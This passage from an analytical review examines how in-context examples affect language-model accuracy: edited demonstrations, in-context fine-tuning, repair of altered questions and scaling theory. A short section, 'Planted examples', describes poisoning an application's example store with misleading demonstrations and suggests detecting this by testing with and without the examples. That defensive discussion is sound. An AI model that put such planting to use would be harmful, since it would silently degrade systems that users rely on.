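| 0 | 19.5% | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 54.2 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 36.6 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 25.6 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.3 | 78.1 |

With five examples, the model scored 54 points lower than it did without examples under the first parser, and 12 points lower under the second. Under the first parser alone, the model would have looked useless with examples. With two examples, its score is 27 points lower under the second parser too, so that drop is at least partly real.

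These figures also count against Dwivedi and Soni's explanation that the score recovered because five examples brought the model back to short answers. Unreadable answers should then have become rarer, but they were most common at three and five examples, where the score was already recovering.

The reason the answers were unreadable is unclear. The example in the paper is a long sentence that ends by classifying the item as "World". The first parser, as printed, would have found this label because it looks for a topic name anywhere in the answer. The sentence also appears to exceed the limit of 20 tokens per answer. The second parser would count an answer as "World" if it mentioned "world markets" but ended with "Business", so some of the remaining errors may be scoring errors.

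### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Correctly labelled examples in a prompt can still do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this with film reviews in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They took sentences labelled positive, such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful". They edited each one to change its sentiment, here by turning "can" into "can't", and changed the label to match. Both versions are correct examples of the task.

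Their prompts held 32 examples, and they replaced some or all of them with edited ones, leaving the test sentences unchanged. As a control, they replaced the examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives accuracy on the test sentences, averaged over 100 runs.

| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary | 16 of 32 edited | All 32 edited | All 32 neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
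| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

When every example was edited, the smaller models did much worse than with no examples. Neutral statements lowered performance far less, so distraction from the task does not by itself explain the drop. The edits barely affected the largest models, including the newest ones, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

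The test was very easy, and most models scored 100% with ordinary examples. The scores without examples are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests the test had only 110 sentences. Harder sentences might have exposed weaknesses in the large models too.

On harder tasks, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the examples without changing the answers. With eight examples of difficult logic problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its 53.0% without examples, while Qwen3.5 27B went from 87.1% to 86.6%. On the more complex of two sets of arithmetic problems, Llama 2 7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, but Llama 2 13B stayed at 56%.

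Their explanation is a "contextual evidence shift". The model uses the examples to work out how to read the next input as well as what the task is. If most of the examples reverse the sentiment of a positive phrase, the model may treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to "I can say this is a beautiful place", which needs no reversal. The amount of harm depends on how much weight the edited examples receive:

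$$m = \sum_{i\in I} w_i$$

Here *I* is the set of edited examples, *w*ᵢ is the influence of example *i* on the prediction, and the influences sum to 1. If 24 of 32 examples are edited and all 32 have equal influence, *m* is 0.75. If the 24 edited examples include the last eight, and each of those eight has three times the influence of each earlier example, *m* is 40/48, or about 0.83.

The position of the edited examples mattered, but not consistently. With 24 edited examples, Llama 2 7B scored 88.2% when they were placed randomly and 77.6% when they came last, closest to the test sentence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.9% with random placement, 97.1% when the edited examples came last and 83.4% when they came first. In Qiu and colleagues' main results, Llama 2 7B scored 80.3% in what seems to be the same random condition, so differences of this size may be partly noise. The researchers did not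 measure the influences *w*ᵢ directly, and they call their account an abstraction, not a full description of the mechanism.

### When the test input is edited too

If the explanation is right, the same edited examples should help when the test sentence is also edited. Qiu and colleagues tested this. Editing a sentence changes its correct answer, so the edited sentences are closer to a challenge set than to adversarial examples.

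| Model, edited test sentences | No examples | 32 ordinary | 8 of 32 edited | All 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

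Ordinary examples lowered accuracy on edited sentences in 11 of the 15 models tested. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 37.3%, well below chance, although the same prompt gave 100% on ordinary sentences. Testing only ordinary sentences would have missed the drop.

Edited examples raised accuracy again in 11 of the 15 models. Mixing them with ordinary examples was often enough. With 8 edited examples among 32, Qwen2.5 32B rose to 85.2% on edited sentences and still scored 100% on ordinary ones. Counterexamples in the prompt can therefore correct the misreading without training, provided the developer knows which kind of sentence causes it.

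The smallest models did not benefit. Qwen3.5 2B got worse as the number of edited examples grew, and with the same prompt it ended at 15.8% on edited sentences but scored 92.1% on ordinary ones. It probably relied on words such as "wonderful" and ignored the "can't" before them, which gives the right answer on ordinary sentences and the wrong one on edited ones.

### Fine-tuning a model to use examples

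Another approach is to train a model in advance to use examples in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken this ability, because the model learns to answer without examples. In-context fine-tuning puts a few labelled examples before each training input, so the model learns to use them. New examples in the prompt can then adapt it further without more training.

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how developers should choose the examples for this training. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, writing database queries and turning requests into structured commands. Each prompt contained at most five examples, but the training itself was not few-shot. The translation models, for instance, trained on 50,000 sentence pairs. They then tested the models with prompts whose examples ranged from unrelated to the input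 to almost identical to it.

A model trained with random examples in its prompts gained little from a closely related example at test time. On inputs that came with such an example, it did worse than a model trained without examples in its prompts. Random examples seldom help with the training input, so the model learns to rely on its weights and ignore the prompt.

When the training examples were always the ones most similar to the input, the model used related examples but was usually weaker when no close example existed. It also tended to copy from its examples. In one test, when asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, it answered with the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", one of the examples in its prompt.

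Their remedy is to vary how similar the examples are during training:

1. Half of the training prompts contain random examples.
2. A quarter contain the examples most similar to the input.
3. A quarter contain one example that is likely to be similar, and random ones for the rest.
4. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, a reworded copy of the input replaces one example, together with the correct answer.

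The third kind is meant to teach the model to tell useful examples from useless ones within a single prompt. The fourth makes sure that some prompts contain a very close match, which a small dataset may lack. When trained this way, the same model translated the Lithuanian sentence instead of copying, and in most tests the method was among the best at every level of similarity.

To see why, Malu and colleagues followed the models during training. They measured copying by shuffling the answers in a prompt so that none was paired with its own question, then checking how closely the output resembled one of the mismatched answers. Models trained on similar examples copied more than the others. Models trained on random examples steadily lost the ability to use a related example.

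Some parts of the recipe may be unnecessary. Leaving out the reworded copies hurt performance with very similar examples, and leaving out the second and third kinds of prompt hurt it with moderately similar ones. But without reworded copies in either, a plain mixture of the first two kinds did as well as the recipe. So the experiments give stronger evidence for variety across training prompts than for contrast within a prompt. Malu and colleagues reported accuracy only in charts and did not test classification, so it is uncertain how much the method would help with the tasks discussed so far.

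### Altered questions and ways to repair them

Typing errors and irrelevant details in the input also lower accuracy when a model works from a prompt. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, used GPT-4o to alter arithmetic questions in five ways. For example, after "Ruby is 6 times older than Sam", it added an irrelevant remark about a clock Ruby had bought for $45. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, averaged over six sets of questions. It scored 84.3% on unaltered questions.

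| Alteration | Plain question | Worked reasoning in the prompt | Question repaired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words in the wrong order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant information | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

Irrelevant information reduced performance the most, by 30% in relative terms. Examples with worked reasoning steps helped against typing errors but not against irrelevant information.

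The last column shows the method that Mu and colleagues propose. GPT-4o receives pairs of altered and original questions and writes an instruction for repairing questions of that kind. A model follows this instruction to rewrite the test question, then answers the repaired question using a second automatically written instruction and some examples. Repairing and answering in a single step worked less well than separating them, and on several tests it did worse than doing nothing.

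The gains are partly due to better prompting. On MultiArith, one of the six sets, the full method scored 95.0% on questions with scrambled letters, while the plain prompt scored 90.5% on intact ones. Mu and colleagues did not report the full method's score on intact questions, so the drop caused by scrambling is unknown, and comparing the method with the plain prompt's 84.3% understates that drop.

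The instructions also came from the same model that had made the alterations, and the repair step was practised on the same five kinds of alteration. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the instructions instead, the method still helped against scrambled letters, raising the average on three datasets from 61.3% to 68.1%. It hardly helped against irrelevant information, scoring 62.0% compared with 61.2% for the plain question. The same model scored 75.8% on the unaltered versions.

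A dictionary-based spelling checker takes less computation than the full method, which uses 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens per question as a plain prompt. But the checker replaces each word without regard to its context, and it can lower accuracy. On one set of arithmetic questions with scrambled letters, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while the full method reached 95.3%. On two other datasets, the checker raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

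Newer models lost much less. The next table shows results on AQUA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra questions, when GPT-4o added irrelevant information.

| Model | Unaltered | Irrelevant information | Question repaired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 70.9 | 78.0 |
| o1-mini | 83.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 80.7 | 81.5 |

The relative drop is 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% for o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Repairing the question made almost no difference to the scores of the two most recent models. With 254 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. None of the four models is current.

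Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, trace part of the sensitivity to a systematic bias: harmless rewordings shift the outputs of a network's components by an amount that does not average out to zero. They show that a developer with access to the weights can remove this bias with a short fine-tuning step instead of retraining the whole model, and they identify conditions under which this does not help. The method can certify robustness to random changes in a prompt, which are weaker than the changes an attacker would search for.

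Theory gives some reason to expect larger models to cope better. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) considers a model given tasks from the least favourable distribution within a distance *ρ* of the one used in pre-training. The largest distance the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, measured by the dimension of its attention heads, so tolerating twice the shift takes four times the capacity. The number of additional examples it needs grows with *ρ*², so if a shift of a certain size requires 10 additional examples, one twice as large requires 40.

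The first result fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that larger models withstood edited examples better. The second assumes that more examples help, but they did not always help Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Scout. A theory about the distribution of tasks also has little bearing on one particular set of badly chosen examples.

### Planted examples

Many applications choose the examples for a prompt automatically from a store of past cases or user feedback, and someone who can add entries to that store could plant misleading ones. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, replacing all 32 examples with edited ones lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 33 points, even though every label was correct. A few planted examples of this kind would do less harm. With 8 of the 32 replaced, no model lost more than 1.5 points on ordinary sentences. Examples with wrong labels, or ones chosen for the damage they do, could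 be more harmful, but the experiment did not test them. Checking the labels in the store would not have caught the edited examples, but testing a model with and without the selected examples would have.

### Causes that remain when the weights are fixed

The drops when examples are given in the prompt cover almost the same range as the drops after fine-tuning. The table compares some of them on sentiment tasks.

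| Model and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge, LM-BFF with K = 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned on all of SST-2 | 95.2 | 66.8 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 98.2 | 93.6 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 ordinary examples | 98.9 | 62.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, no examples | 100.0 | 84.5 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 32 ordinary examples | 100.0 | 46.1 | 54% |
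| Qwen3.5 27B, 32 ordinary examples | 100.0 | 96.7 | 3% |

The ALBERT rows use AdvGLUE and the others use Qiu and colleagues' edited sentences, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. It does show that leaving the weights unchanged does not by itself protect a model. The most informative comparisons are between rows for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, 32 ordinary examples hardly changed clean accuracy but greatly increased the drop in accuracy on the edited sentences.

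Utama and colleagues saw something similar on HANS when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, and suspected that training had overwritten useful behaviour. That cannot be the cause here, because deleting the examples from the prompt brings back the original model. They also proposed that the examples lacked counterexamples to the shortcut, which can do harm in a prompt as well as in training. Adding edited sentences to the prompt restored much of the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.5 9B, which is consistent with this second explanation.

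Shortcuts that the model learned in pre-training also remain, since they are in the weights, as does its difficulty with misspelled words. Giving the examples in the prompt removes other causes, such as random output weights and overfitting to a small sample, but it makes the model sensitive to the number and order of examples and prone to copying answers from the prompt. LM-BFF fine-tunes with worked examples in the input, so it could have both sets of problems.

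The remedies also differ, because adversarial training and penalties on weight changes require training. With a fixed model, a developer can only change the instructions or the input, or change or remove the examples. For Llama 3.3 70B on AG News, removing the examples was the best choice. Neither Dwivedi and Soni nor Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the examples they put in the prompts, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on them would have done more or less harm.
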